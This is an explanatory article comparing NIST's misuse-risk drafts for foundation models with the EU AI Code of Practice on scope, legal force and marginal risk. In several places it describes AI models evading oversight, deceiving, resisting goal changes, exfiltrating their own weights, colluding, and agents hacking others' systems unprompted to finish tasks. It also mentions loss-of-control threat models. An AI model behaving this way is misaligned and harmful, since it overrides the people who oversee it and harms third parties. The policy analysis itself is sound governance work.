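# US misuse-risk guidance for foundation models and the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice compared

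## What are the two documents, and what legal force does each have?

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, published *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) as a draft for public comment in July 2024 and a second draft under the same title (2025) in January 2025. The European Union published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Of its three chapters, Safety and Security ("the Code" for short) is the counterpart to the NIST drafts. The drafts and the Code both describe how companies that build the most capable AI models should look for dangers in a model and control them. The NIST drafts are advice and deal only with deliberate misuse, while the Code covers a wider set of dangers and is backed by a law.

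### Foundation models and their weights

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on a broad mass of data, without deciding in advance how people will use it. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are foundation models, which also run inside programming tools and customer-service software. During training, computers adjust billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model predicts its data well. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

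Many developers keep the weights on servers they control and let customers send requests over the internet, usually through an application programming interface (API). The developer can then filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. People who download them can run the model privately and fine-tune it, meaning train it a little further on new data. Fine-tuning can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Many safeguards (measures that make a model harder to misuse) work only while the developer controls access to the weights.

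### The NIST drafts

The US guidance began with Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and the Federal Register published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. Congress does not vote on it, and a later president can cancel it.

Section 3(k) of the order contains the definition on which both NIST drafts rest. A dual-use foundation model is one that learned from broad data, generally without human labelling, has at least tens of billions of parameters and works across many contexts. It must also perform very well at tasks that seriously endanger national security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. Three examples accompany the definition:

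- a model that makes it much easier for non-experts to produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- a model that finds and exploits software flaws automatically, and so enables powerful cyberattacks on many kinds of target;
- a model that escapes human control or oversight through deception.

A model meets the definition even if users can access it only with safeguards in place.

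Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, 270 days to establish guidelines that would let developers carry out red-teaming (structured attempts to find a system's flaws by attacking it) and guidelines for assessing and managing the safety of dual-use foundation models. The US AI Safety Institute, a new body inside NIST, wrote the guidance and released the first draft on 26 July 2024, the 270th day, as the advocacy group Center for AI Policy noted in its *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). Comments were due by 9 September, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024).

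NIST announced the second draft on 15 January 2025 in *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which reports that more than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society sent feedback. NIST added an appendix on how to measure misuse risk and two long ones that apply the guidance to chemical and biological weapons and to cyberattacks. It also put more weight on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Developers of open-weight models and companies further along the supply chain, such as cloud providers and app stores, received more attention. NIST asked for further comments by 15 March 2025.

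Both drafts are organized around seven objectives, each a result that NIST wants developers to aim for. Each objective has a set of practices, which are suggested ways of reaching it. The first draft has 21 practices and the second has 20. Each practice comes with recommendations for carrying it out well and a list of documentation that could show whether and how a company did so.

Practice 1.2 in the second draft is typical. NIST suggests that a developer draw up threat profiles before training a model. Each profile names who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks that person would need to complete, which of those tasks the model would help with, and the resulting harm. The recommendations include using real data, case studies or expert opinion to find gaps. NIST also suggests documenting the list of profiles, how the company chose them and judged the coverage adequate, and a plan for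 updating the list.

All of the NIST guidance is optional, and the second draft makes this clearer than the first. The opening sentence refers to "guidelines" in the first draft and "voluntary guidelines" in the second. NIST also added that organisations can meet the objectives "in a manner they deem appropriate and proportionate", and warned that its recommendations would not suit every case. In both drafts, NIST admits that a company could follow every practice and still have its model misused.

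### The AI Act and the Code

The EU started from a statute, the AI Act. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages, according to the opening of an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). The Act binds companies that put models on the EU market wherever they have their offices, including in California.

The Act calls a foundation model a "general-purpose AI model". Such a model "displays significant generality", can do a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can form part of many other systems. Unlike the American definition, this one has no minimum size or danger test, so it covers many harmless models. The Act considers danger at a higher tier, which consists of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists duties for all providers (the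 Act's word for companies that bring a model to market) and additional duties for providers of models in the higher tier. Both sets of duties have applied since 2 August 2025.

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, sets out the duties of every provider of a general-purpose AI model. Providers must keep technical documentation ready for the authorities, give usable information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers that release a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model falls into the Act's highest category, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk".

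Systemic risk is a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models that significantly affects the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Article 51 of the EU AI Act classes a model as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable tests and benchmarks, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic calculations on decimal numbers. A chip doing a million billion of these a second would take over 300 years to reach that total, and ten thousand such chips would take about twelve days.

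Compute is a practical trigger because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, while nobody knows exactly what the finished model will be able to do. But NIST warned in the second draft that compute has limited precision as a guide and an uncertain relationship to a model's capabilities and misuse risks. To correct for this, European lawmakers let the Commission classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and move the threshold as technology changes. A provider above the threshold can contest the presumption by showing, from the model's capabilities, that it presents no systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge explained in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). According to *Recital 112*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the provider should notify the AI Office, the Commission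 department that supervises these models, within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will.

Providers of systemic-risk models then have four further duties under *Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
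- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Article 55 sets out these duties in half a page and does not specify which tests count as state of the art or how much cybersecurity is adequate.

The Act fills that gap with codes of practice. Under Article 56, the AI Office facilitates their drafting and may invite providers to take part, with support from civil society, industry and academia. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, check the result against Articles 53 and 55. Lawmakers wanted a code by 2 May 2025. If no adequate code had existed by 2 August, the Commission could have imposed its own common rules, which gave companies a reason to want the drafting to succeed.

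Independent experts prepared the Code in a process open to many interested parties, and it came out on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late. The Commission and the AI Board confirmed it as adequate at the start of August. According to the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Transparency and Copyright chapters offer every provider a way to show compliance with Article 53. The Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few companies with systemic-risk models, and it details how they can meet their obligations under Article 55.

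That chapter has ten commitments, each broken down into more specific measures. They address many of the same topics as NIST's seven objectives, in a different order.

| Subject | NIST second draft: objectives | The Code: commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Overall plan | 2. Plan to manage misuse risk | 1. Adopt a Framework, the document on how the company assesses and limits severe risks |
| Finding risks | 1. Identify potential misuse risk | 2. Identify systemic risks |
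| Measuring risks | 4. Measure misuse risk | 3. Analyse systemic risks |
| Deciding what is acceptable | No separate objective | 4. Determine whether systemic risks are acceptable |
| Safeguards | 5. Mitigate misuse risk before deployments | 5. Safety mitigations |
| Security | 3. Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary) | 6. Security mitigations |
| After release | 6. Monitor and respond to misuse | 9. Report serious incidents (monitoring comes under 3) |
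| Disclosure and records | 7. Disclose misuse risk management practices | 7. Submit a Model Report to the AI Office; 10. Keep further documentation and publish summaries |
| Responsibility inside the company | No separate objective | 8. Allocate responsibility for systemic risk |

### Two kinds of voluntary

NIST calls its drafts voluntary and the Commission calls the Code voluntary, but the word means much less in the second case.

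The NIST drafts are not legally binding, since NIST is not a regulator and no statute requires companies to follow them. Companies can use their own methods instead, and NIST suggests only that they keep comparable records and explain why those methods work at least as well.

The drafts could once have been tied to a binding duty. In Executive Order 14110, Biden also told the Secretary of Commerce to make developers of dual-use foundation models report to the government, including the results of red-team tests based on NIST's guidance. Until the Secretary set other conditions, the duty was to cover any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Because the duty would have been only to report, a company could have reported poor test results or skipped most of the 20 practices without breaching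 it. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, five days after the second draft was published, which ended the possible connection (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, for the rescission date).

Signing the Code is also voluntary, but the four duties in Article 55 bind every provider of a systemic-risk model on the EU market, whether or not it signs, and the Commission can fine a provider that breaches them. In deciding whether to sign, a company chooses how it will show that it complies.

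According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing, the Commission will focus on checking that signatories follow the Code. Providers that do not sign must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means, report their measures to the AI Office and explain how those measures satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing their measures with the Code's, so the Code serves as a benchmark even for companies that reject it. Non-signatories may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models because, in the Commission's view, the AI Office understands less about what they are doing. A company can sign only some chapters, but must then demonstrate compliance by other means for the rest.

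The Code's statement of objectives notes that signing is not conclusive proof of compliance. Under Article 55, only a harmonised standard, a technical norm that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request, gives a company a presumption of conformity. A company that meets the standard counts as compliant, as far as the standard covers the duty, unless someone shows otherwise. Until a harmonised standard appears, signatories may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but without that presumption. In a separate *General FAQ* on its guidelines, the European Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, so judges could in principle find that a measure in the Code falls short of the law.

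The AI Office committed to treating signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not implemented every measure immediately after signing, and gave the cybersecurity measures as an example of work that takes time. It will review the Code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any new version. Signatories can withdraw at any time, but they must still meet the Article 55 duties and find another way to show that they do.

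## Which risks does each document cover?

NIST's guidance focuses on people who deliberately use a model to do harm. The Code of Practice requires signatories to look for harm whether the cause is a criminal, a careless scientist or the model's own behaviour.

### Deliberate misuse in the NIST drafts

In the second draft, NIST defines misuse risk as the risk that someone will deliberately misuse an AI model to cause harm. The size of the risk depends on how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. The harm must also affect national security or public safety, and NIST uses "public safety" as shorthand for security, economic security and public health or safety.

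NIST's scenarios are helping someone develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, enabling cyberattacks, and generating child sexual abuse material (CSAM) or non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) of real people. NIST classes help with weapons as a potential future harm and the abusive images as a current one. The list is open-ended because NIST expects the ways of misusing models to keep changing.

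NIST's first draft, from July 2024, also listed models that "aid deception and obfuscation". The phrase echoes the executive order's wording about models that escape human control, though as a form of misuse it reads more naturally as help with fraud or propaganda. NIST dropped it from the second draft in January 2025. The first draft excluded bias, discrimination and hallucination (a model stating falsehoods as fact). In the second, NIST says more generally that the guidance does not address every important risk, and a footnote excludes accidental harms to public safety. For other risks, NIST refers developers to its general AI Risk Management Framework and a companion profile on generative AI.

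That footnote matters because each threat profile a developer writes at the start must include someone who wants to misuse the model. The later steps of estimating risk, testing the model and choosing safeguards all build on those profiles, so the process leaves out harms that nobody intends.

The exclusion fits badly with the definition NIST borrowed from Executive Order 14110, which includes models that escape human control through deception. A model could therefore fall under the guidance because it might escape its developer's control, yet the guidance offers the developer no practice for dealing with that. NIST treats AI agents (models that carry out many-step tasks with software tools) as instruments of an attacker, who might use one to automate a whole chain of hacking steps. The one exception to this focus on deliberate misuse is a sentence in the appendix on chemical and biological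 misuse, where NIST says that organisations may also consider unintentional harm from researchers who lack safety expertise or oversight.

### Systemic risk and the Code's two-part method

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk does not mention intent. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* reprints the definition in an appendix and breaks it into three tests, and a risk must pass all of them. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed what the most advanced models can do. It must significantly affect the EU market. It must also be able to spread at scale through the value chain, meaning the companies and products that build on the model.

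*Recital 110*, in the Act's preamble, gives examples of the risks lawmakers had in mind, including models that copy themselves or train other models, harmful bias, disinformation that threatens democratic values, and a single event that sets off a chain reaction across an entire city.

The Code turns this definition into a two-part method. Every signatory must assess four specified risks for each systemic-risk model:

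- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.** The model enables attacks or accidents, for instance by making it much easier for malicious people to obtain and use such weapons.
- **Loss of control.** People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence.** The model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by finding software flaws and writing the code to exploit them.
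- **Harmful manipulation.** The model helps distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or messages tailored to each person.

The Code's weapons and cyber categories largely match NIST's, although its weapons category also covers accidents. NIST's second draft lists nothing like the Code's categories for loss of control and harmful manipulation.

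A signatory must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It compiles a list of candidates from general research, its knowledge of its own and similar models, serious incidents and near misses, and any relevant information from the AI Office. The Code lists many examples to draw on, including discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to public mental health, environmental harm and concentration of power. To decide which candidates are systemic, the signatory applies the three tests from the Act and also considers whether a risk would materialise faster than safeguards could respond, whether it could set off other risks, how hard the damage would be to undo, and whether a handful of people could cause it. It then writes scenarios for each systemic risk it has identified.

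The EU Code mentions child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) only among its examples. Since people already make such images with existing models, a signatory could argue that the risk is not specific to the most advanced capabilities and so fails the Code's first test. The US drafts are narrower overall but firmer on this subject, because NIST names these images as a central case of misuse.

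### Tendencies as a source of risk

NIST's practices deal mainly with what a model can help someone do. Signatories to the Code must also consider what the model tends to do, or its propensities. The Code's list of these includes misalignment with human intent, a tendency to deceive or manipulate, harmful resistance to having the model's goals changed, power-seeking, collusion with other AI systems, and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties that would bind a person in the same position.

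Besides propensities, there are two other groups of risk sources. The first is capabilities, including the ability to evade oversight and to recognise when someone is testing the model. The second is the model's circumstances, such as its access to tools and how closely people supervise it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) cites hallucination and the degree of human oversight as examples of risk sources other than capabilities.

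The documents differ in the same way on insider threats. NIST asks developers to consider insiders who might steal or leak a model, and gives the example of a person who helps develop or deploy the model and turns malicious. The Code's glossary also counts AI models as possible insiders, and the threats it lists include a model copying its own weights out of secure storage.

Evidence about such behaviour was thin when the Code was written, and here the Code invokes the precautionary principle. In EU law, this principle lets authorities act against a serious danger before scientists have fully established it. In the Code's opening recitals, signatories recognise that the principle matters most for systemic risks that cannot be fully assessed because data are missing or poor. They therefore agree to consider current trends in AI adoption and research, as well as harm that has already happened,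 when they look for risks. NIST also wants developers to forecast a model's capabilities before training it, but chiefly from evidence about similar models already in use, and it does not invoke the precautionary principle. The recital does not specify how much evidence is enough, so signatories still have to judge how seriously to take a danger that nobody has yet observed.

### Three scenarios

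**A novice gets help towards a weapon.** Suppose someone with little training uses a model to work out how to make a biological agent. Both documents cover this case. NIST includes a lone actor with malicious intent and limited expertise among its three example profiles, and suggests examining which barriers the model would lower. These may be technical, such as fixing a failed laboratory step, or operational, such as finding substitutes for materials that suppliers restrict. NIST adds motivational barriers, since someone who would otherwise have given up may be tempted by a plan that looks manageable. Under the Code, the case falls within the first specified risk. If the novice were an honest student who released something by mistake, the Code would still cover the case as an accident, while NIST would leave the developer free to ignore it.

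In 2026, AI companies disclosed incidents in which an agent given an ordinary task hacked into somebody else's computers to finish it, without being told to. If a user had ordered such a break-in, NIST's appendix on cyber misuse would apply in detail. When no user orders it, the harm is accidental and falls outside the guidance. A developer following the guidance would probably have tested whether the model can hack, but nothing in the practices would lead the developer to test whether the model would do so unprompted. Monitoring designed to catch malicious users could also miss an agent working for an honest one.

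The Code requires signatories to consider loss of control, using its list of model propensities. One break-in at a small firm would not amount to a systemic risk, because the AI Act requires a significant impact on the EU market. But signatories must assess loss of control before release, whether or not an incident has taken place.

**A model is used to sway voters at scale.** A campaign or a foreign government uses a model to hold millions of tailored conversations and shift an election. The Code classifies this as harmful manipulation, one of its four mandatory risks, and lists undermining democratic processes among the consequences. NIST's position is less clear. The misuse is deliberate, and a developer might decide that foreign interference endangers national security and write a threat profile for it. But the second draft does not list election interference, and its two detailed appendices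 cover other subjects.

The Code's treatment of election interference also changed during drafting. Fortune (2025) reported that the first version required companies to treat large-scale disinformation as a systemic risk. The second dropped that term but kept large-scale manipulation that threatens democratic values, with election interference as an example. The final text defines the risk by how someone tries to influence people, so signatories need not decide which political claims are false.

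### How wide should the scope be?

A narrow scope makes it easier for developers to test for the risks it covers. When an attacker needs to complete a known series of tasks, a developer can check how much the model helps with each. NIST notes that laboratory work has clear technical requirements, which makes systematic analysis possible, and that evaluators can let a model attack realistic computer systems in an isolated environment. It describes automated tests of social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information) as less mature, because someone has to assess how the model interacts with humans. Testing a model's effect on an election would be even harder.

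NIST acknowledges that there have been too few chemical and biological attacks to estimate the baseline risk well. In its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies dangers from advanced AI, accepted the focus on misuse but warned that evaluations could create a false sense of security. It also asked for later guidance on accidents and misalignment.

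The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, made a second, practical argument for a narrow scope. It told NIST that no single document could sensibly cover every kind of risk (CDT, 2025). It added that developers should not read an exclusion as permission to neglect a risk, and that planning, testing and monitoring for misuse also help to control other harms.

CDT had been more critical six months earlier, when it and Data & Society (2024) called the exclusion of bias, discrimination and hallucination a significant failure. They argued that the exclusion would suggest to developers that misuse against marginalised groups mattered less, even though such harms were probably at least as common as the ones NIST covered. They also argued that developers cannot manage the excluded risks separately from the rest. Non-consensual intimate images mostly target women and LGBTQ people,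 while automated data filters often remove a disproportionate share of LGBTQ people's images. A developer that builds a safeguard against abusive images without checking it for bias could therefore fail to protect some of the people most at risk. This objection holds even for someone who cares only about the risks on NIST's list.

The same comments also support the other side, since CDT and Data & Society observe that assessments of a foundation model often fail to predict the risks of the applications built on it. A model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear could matter a great deal in a political chatbot but hardly at all in a reminder app. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) similarly asks NIST to separate predictable risks from those that depend on context. If outcomes depend mostly on context, the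 company that builds the application may be better placed than the model's developer to prevent discrimination.

European critics fought over the same ground in March 2025. In the third draft of the Code, the drafters had moved risks to fundamental rights, along with CSAM and NCII, into an appendix of risks that companies could choose to consider. More than a dozen organisations and researchers, among them the Ada Lovelace Institute and ARTICLE 19, objected in *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025). They answered three arguments for the change:

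- To the argument that companies already had safety frameworks that fitted the shorter list, they replied that all but one of the frameworks the drafters had cited failed to address human rights and child abuse material meaningfully.
- To the argument that these harms arise in finished applications, they replied that developers shape them through training and fine-tuning, and that the Act gives model developers duties whatever others must do.
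- To the argument that systemic risks must come from high-impact capabilities, they replied that the Act also covers models with an equivalent impact, and that the lawmakers who negotiated it had rejected the narrower reading.

The experts who led the drafting continued to defend the capability test. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they wrote that the definition centers on risks specific to capabilities at or beyond the level of the most advanced models, and that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would face these duties. Article 3(65) supports their reading because it ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities. But the same definition also names fundamental rights, so the critics have a good case that lawmakers wanted those protected too. Others thought the drafters had gone too far. An essay in Verfassungsblog (2025), a blog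 on constitutional law, argued that the draft added new duties instead of only clarifying existing ones, without input from the European Parliament or oversight by member states.

The best argument for a broad scope is that harm can occur without a malicious user. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, told NIST in its *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025) that as agents act on one another's decisions, the link between what the original deployer intended and what eventually happens will weaken. It asked NIST to recognise that a model could be an insider threat, for example by drifting beyond its permitted task or colluding with other agents to get round controls. NIST had reason to recommend at least modest steps, such as testing for unprompted behaviour. The institute itself called the research underdeveloped, so NIST could fairly have replied that good practice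 did not yet exist, but it already recommends many practices that it describes as immature. Loss of control is also a security problem under the executive order's definition, so adding it would not have turned the guidance into a general code of AI ethics.

The final Code compromises on the harder case of discrimination and similar harms. Signatories must draw on the wider list of examples when they identify risks, which restores much of what the civil society groups had asked for. But each company applies the capability test itself and can conclude that nothing beyond the four specified risks is systemic. CSET reports that AI companies already seem selective about which risks they address, citing a review in which fewer than half of the firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale harm. Companies will probably focus on the four mandatory risks unless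 the AI Office challenges what they leave out.

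## How does each document decide whether a risk is acceptable?

Once a developer has listed the risks, it has to decide how much of each to tolerate. Older industries often set numerical limits, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives two examples. American aviation guidance allows failures that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable. Neither NIST nor the Code sets such a figure. NIST suggests estimating how much harm a model would add and comparing that with the developer's own tolerance. The Code requires signatories to define capability levels in advance and bars them from going ahead if they cannot judge the risk acceptable.

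### NIST: estimating the added harm

Before training, the developer studies similar models already in use, which NIST calls proxy models in the second draft. It collects evidence on how often people misuse them, how much they help with dangerous tasks and how well their safeguards work. Less similar models can also be informative. For example, if a weaker model already poses a misuse risk, the developer should prioritize measuring that risk.

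This evidence informs the threat profiles, which link an attacker to a chain of tasks and a harm. One capability may need several profiles. For example, a criminal gang and a hostile state would use automatic discovery of software flaws differently. For chemical and biological weapons, NIST thinks detailed profiles are necessary mainly when a model may extend what malicious people can already do. Otherwise, comparing the model with proxy models will usually be enough.

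For each profile, the developer estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, in numbers or in words. NIST lists several things to take into account:

- how many people might want to cause the harm, and how capable they are;
- barriers that have nothing to do with AI, such as controls on dangerous materials;
- how well society could defend itself;
- tools that attackers already have, including existing AI models.

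The last item leads to the concept of marginal risk, which the second draft uses as its measure throughout the guidance. If a model only repeats what a search engine would find, its marginal risk is close to zero, even if its answers look alarming.

The developer then chooses safeguards by weighing their costs and benefits in light of its own risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is prepared to accept. That tolerance may reflect legal duties and may change. NIST lists an increase in a model's expected benefits as a reason to revise the plan. CDT welcomed the fuller guidance on weighing benefits against risks. The drawback is that a company that expects large benefits from a product can accept more risk and still follow the guidance.

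NIST's first draft recommended that organisations name a level of misuse risk they would consider unacceptable, and deploy a model only if the risk fell within their tolerance, according to *Comments on the Initial Public Draft of NIST AI 800-1* (Schuett, Williams and colleagues, 2024). The second draft is less firm. It treats tolerance as one consideration in planning safeguards, and suggests that developers record why they judged a release to be within their limits.

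Just before release, the developer assesses the risk that remains after safeguards. If the developer cannot manage that risk adequately, NIST advises it to "determine whether the deployment should be modified or delayed". It could add safeguards, take more time to improve its risk estimate or release the model to fewer people. An appendix suggests that delaying development itself may be appropriate in severe cases. But the wording "determine whether" lets the developer decide to release the model unchanged.

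NIST also suggests considering a margin of safety, a buffer between the estimated risk and the risk that may materialise. Attackers keep learning how to use a model and get round its safeguards after its release, so tests can understate the eventual danger. NIST recommends a larger margin where the risk is more severe or less certain.

### The Code: tiers that the company sets in advance

Signatories to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* must also estimate probability and severity. They can use a label such as "moderate", a matrix, or a range of percentages and euros. The decision itself, however, rests mainly on risk tiers. Under Measure 4.1 a signatory must define tiers for each systemic risk it has identified, and each set of tiers must meet three conditions:

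- The signatory defines the tiers by what the model can do, and may add other measures, such as the model's propensities or an estimate of risk.
- The tiers are measurable.
- At least one tier is higher than the model has reached.

In a hypothetical set of tiers for biological weapons, a model in the lowest tier explains what textbooks contain, a model in the middle tier helps a trained biologist past a difficult step, and a model in the top tier guides a novice through the whole process. If a company's model is already in the top tier, the company must define a higher one. Otherwise, it would have no further tier to measure against.

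For risks outside the four mandatory ones, a signatory may use other criteria if tiers do not suit the risk. This exception is reasonable because, as Ziosi and colleagues observe, capability measures work poorly for dangers that do not show up in a model's performance, such as harm to fundamental rights. But the exception also means that the risks civil society groups fought to keep in the Code have the loosest test of acceptability.

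In its Framework, the signatory must justify its tiers, outline the safeguards each would trigger, and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. In the Model Report, it must justify in detail its decision to accept the risks of the model covered, and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

The Code requires a safety margin that allows for capabilities improving after the assessment, for tests that failed to bring out everything the model can do, and for people (or the model itself) defeating the safeguards. The company chooses the size of the margin, as it does with NIST's optional one.

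Under Measure 4.2 of the EU Code, a signatory may proceed only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. The rule applies to developing and using the model as well as selling it, so a company cannot avoid it by keeping a dangerous model in-house. If the risks are unacceptable, or the signatory can foresee that they soon will be, it must restrict, withhold, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. It must also add safeguards and repeat the assessment. NIST's guidance has no equivalent obligation to stop.

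### Why tiers use capabilities instead of harm

Schuett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British nonprofit, defended tiers based on capabilities in their comments to NIST. They argued that estimates of harm were still too unreliable to base release decisions on. Developers can measure capabilities more reliably. Limits on harm are more principled, because people ultimately care about how likely and how severe the harm is. The group therefore proposed using them mainly to work out where the capability limits should be. SIIA, an American software industry association, shared the worry about measurement and asked NIST to label practices as "aspirational" where technical guidance did not yet exist.

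A capability is still only a proxy for harm, and Ziosi and colleagues object that capability limits often leave out conditions outside the model, including who the attackers are. A harmless capability may become dangerous as the number of attackers grows. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) instead define tiers by expected harm in *Risk Tiers*, an Oxford memo, and argue that setting tiers in advance forces companies to identify risks and plan their responses. The Code allows signatories to include risk estimates in their tiers but does not require them to.

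### A worked example of marginal risk

Suppose, using invented numbers, that criminals have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of carrying out a cyberattack that would cost €100 million. The expected loss is the probability times the cost, or €100,000 a year. A developer finds that its new model would raise the probability by a fifth, to 1.2 in 1,000, and so raise the expected loss to €120,000. The model's marginal risk is the increase of €20,000 a year.

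*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler et al., 2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. For the same reason, "a fifth" alone would not show how much this increase matters.

Suppose a rival has already released an equally capable model with equally weak safeguards, so the probability is already 1.2 in 1,000. If everyone who would misuse the new model could use the rival's just as easily, the new release leaves the expected loss at €120,000, and its marginal risk is zero. This follows from NIST's advice to count existing models among attackers' alternatives. Before the rival's release, the same model's marginal risk would have been €20,000.

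The zero depends on several assumptions. In a GovAI policy brief, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, set out three that must hold for misuse:

- attackers know that the rival's model can help them;
- they can switch to it with little trouble;
- using both models together gives them no extra help.

They call the first two questionable and the third unlikely. If some attackers would never have found the rival's model, the second release might raise the probability to 1.25 in 1,000, and its marginal risk would be €5,000. A developer also has to know that the rival's model is as capable and as poorly protected as its own, and companies seldom publish enough for outsiders to tell.

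The argument that a new model adds no risk if a similar one already exists is weaker still for accidents and loss of control. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of escaping human control. Adding a second, similar model could double the probability that at least one escapes, because each might do so independently. Likewise, a chatbot's harmful habit affects more people if a second company's chatbot has it too. This matters more for the Code than for NIST's guidance, which leaves out unintended harm.

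### How small increases add up

Suppose instead that five developers release models one after another, and each model raises the probability to 1.2 times its previous level.

| Models released | Attacks per 1,000 years | Expected yearly loss | Added by the latest model | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | €100,000 | – | – |
| 1 | 1.20 | €120,000 | €20,000 | €20,000 |
| 2 | 1.44 | €144,000 | €24,000 | €44,000 |
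| 3 | 1.73 | €172,800 | €28,800 | €72,800 |
| 4 | 2.07 | €207,360 | €34,560 | €107,360 |
| 5 | 2.49 | €248,832 | €41,472 | €148,832 |

If each developer tolerates up to €45,000 of added loss, all five releases pass, yet together they multiply the original risk by about 2.5. A safety margin helps only a little. If each developer cut its limit by a tenth, to €40,500, only the fifth release would fail, and the first four would already have more than doubled the risk.

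*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes the same problem in AI companies' safety policies. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, while a post-AI baseline includes the riskiest models already available. Companies don't consistently say which they use. If they drift towards post-AI baselines, each model can look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

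### The dispute over marginal risk

Many commenters on NIST's first draft wanted more emphasis on marginal risk. The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies and research institutions that promotes open AI development, argued that the draft asked for safeguards without weighing a model's benefits or its marginal risk. It noted that the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another agency in the Commerce Department, had used marginal risk in its July 2024 report on models with downloadable weights. NTIA reasoned that the government should not restrict such models more than alternatives with a similar balance of benefits and risks. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Jung, 2024), written for a technology policy think tank, cited the same report. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Response to US AISI RFC* (2024) asked NIST to clarify that its guidance should not discourage open release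 without evidence of marginal risk.

They are right that a developer should not be held responsible for a danger that would exist without its model. A rule that ignored this would block useful products for little gain in safety. Williams and colleagues also consider marginal risk generally sensible, and easier to measure than total risk because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence on how likely they are. But they criticize baselines that include competitors' models.

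With those baselines, the least careful company can set the standard for the rest. If one company drops a safeguard, others can say that keeping theirs no longer makes the world safer, and drop them too. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. Koessler and colleagues also warn that if the baseline counts models that competitors are expected to release, each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

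Some critics reject the concept of marginal risk altogether. A LessWrong post, *marginal risk is bs*, compares AI developers to a laboratory that does risky virus research with poor security and considers how much danger it adds, given that others are running similar risks. Williams and colleagues note that biosecurity researchers occasionally reason this way, but under strict regulatory oversight that AI developers do not face.

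European transport regulators use a comparison that works in the opposite direction. Their rule, known by the French abbreviation GAMAB, requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. Applied to AI, it would stop a developer from adding even the first €20,000 in the example. The rule is easier to apply to a train that replaces an older one than to an AI model, because older models usually stay in circulation alongside the new one.

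### Would a fixed baseline solve the problem?

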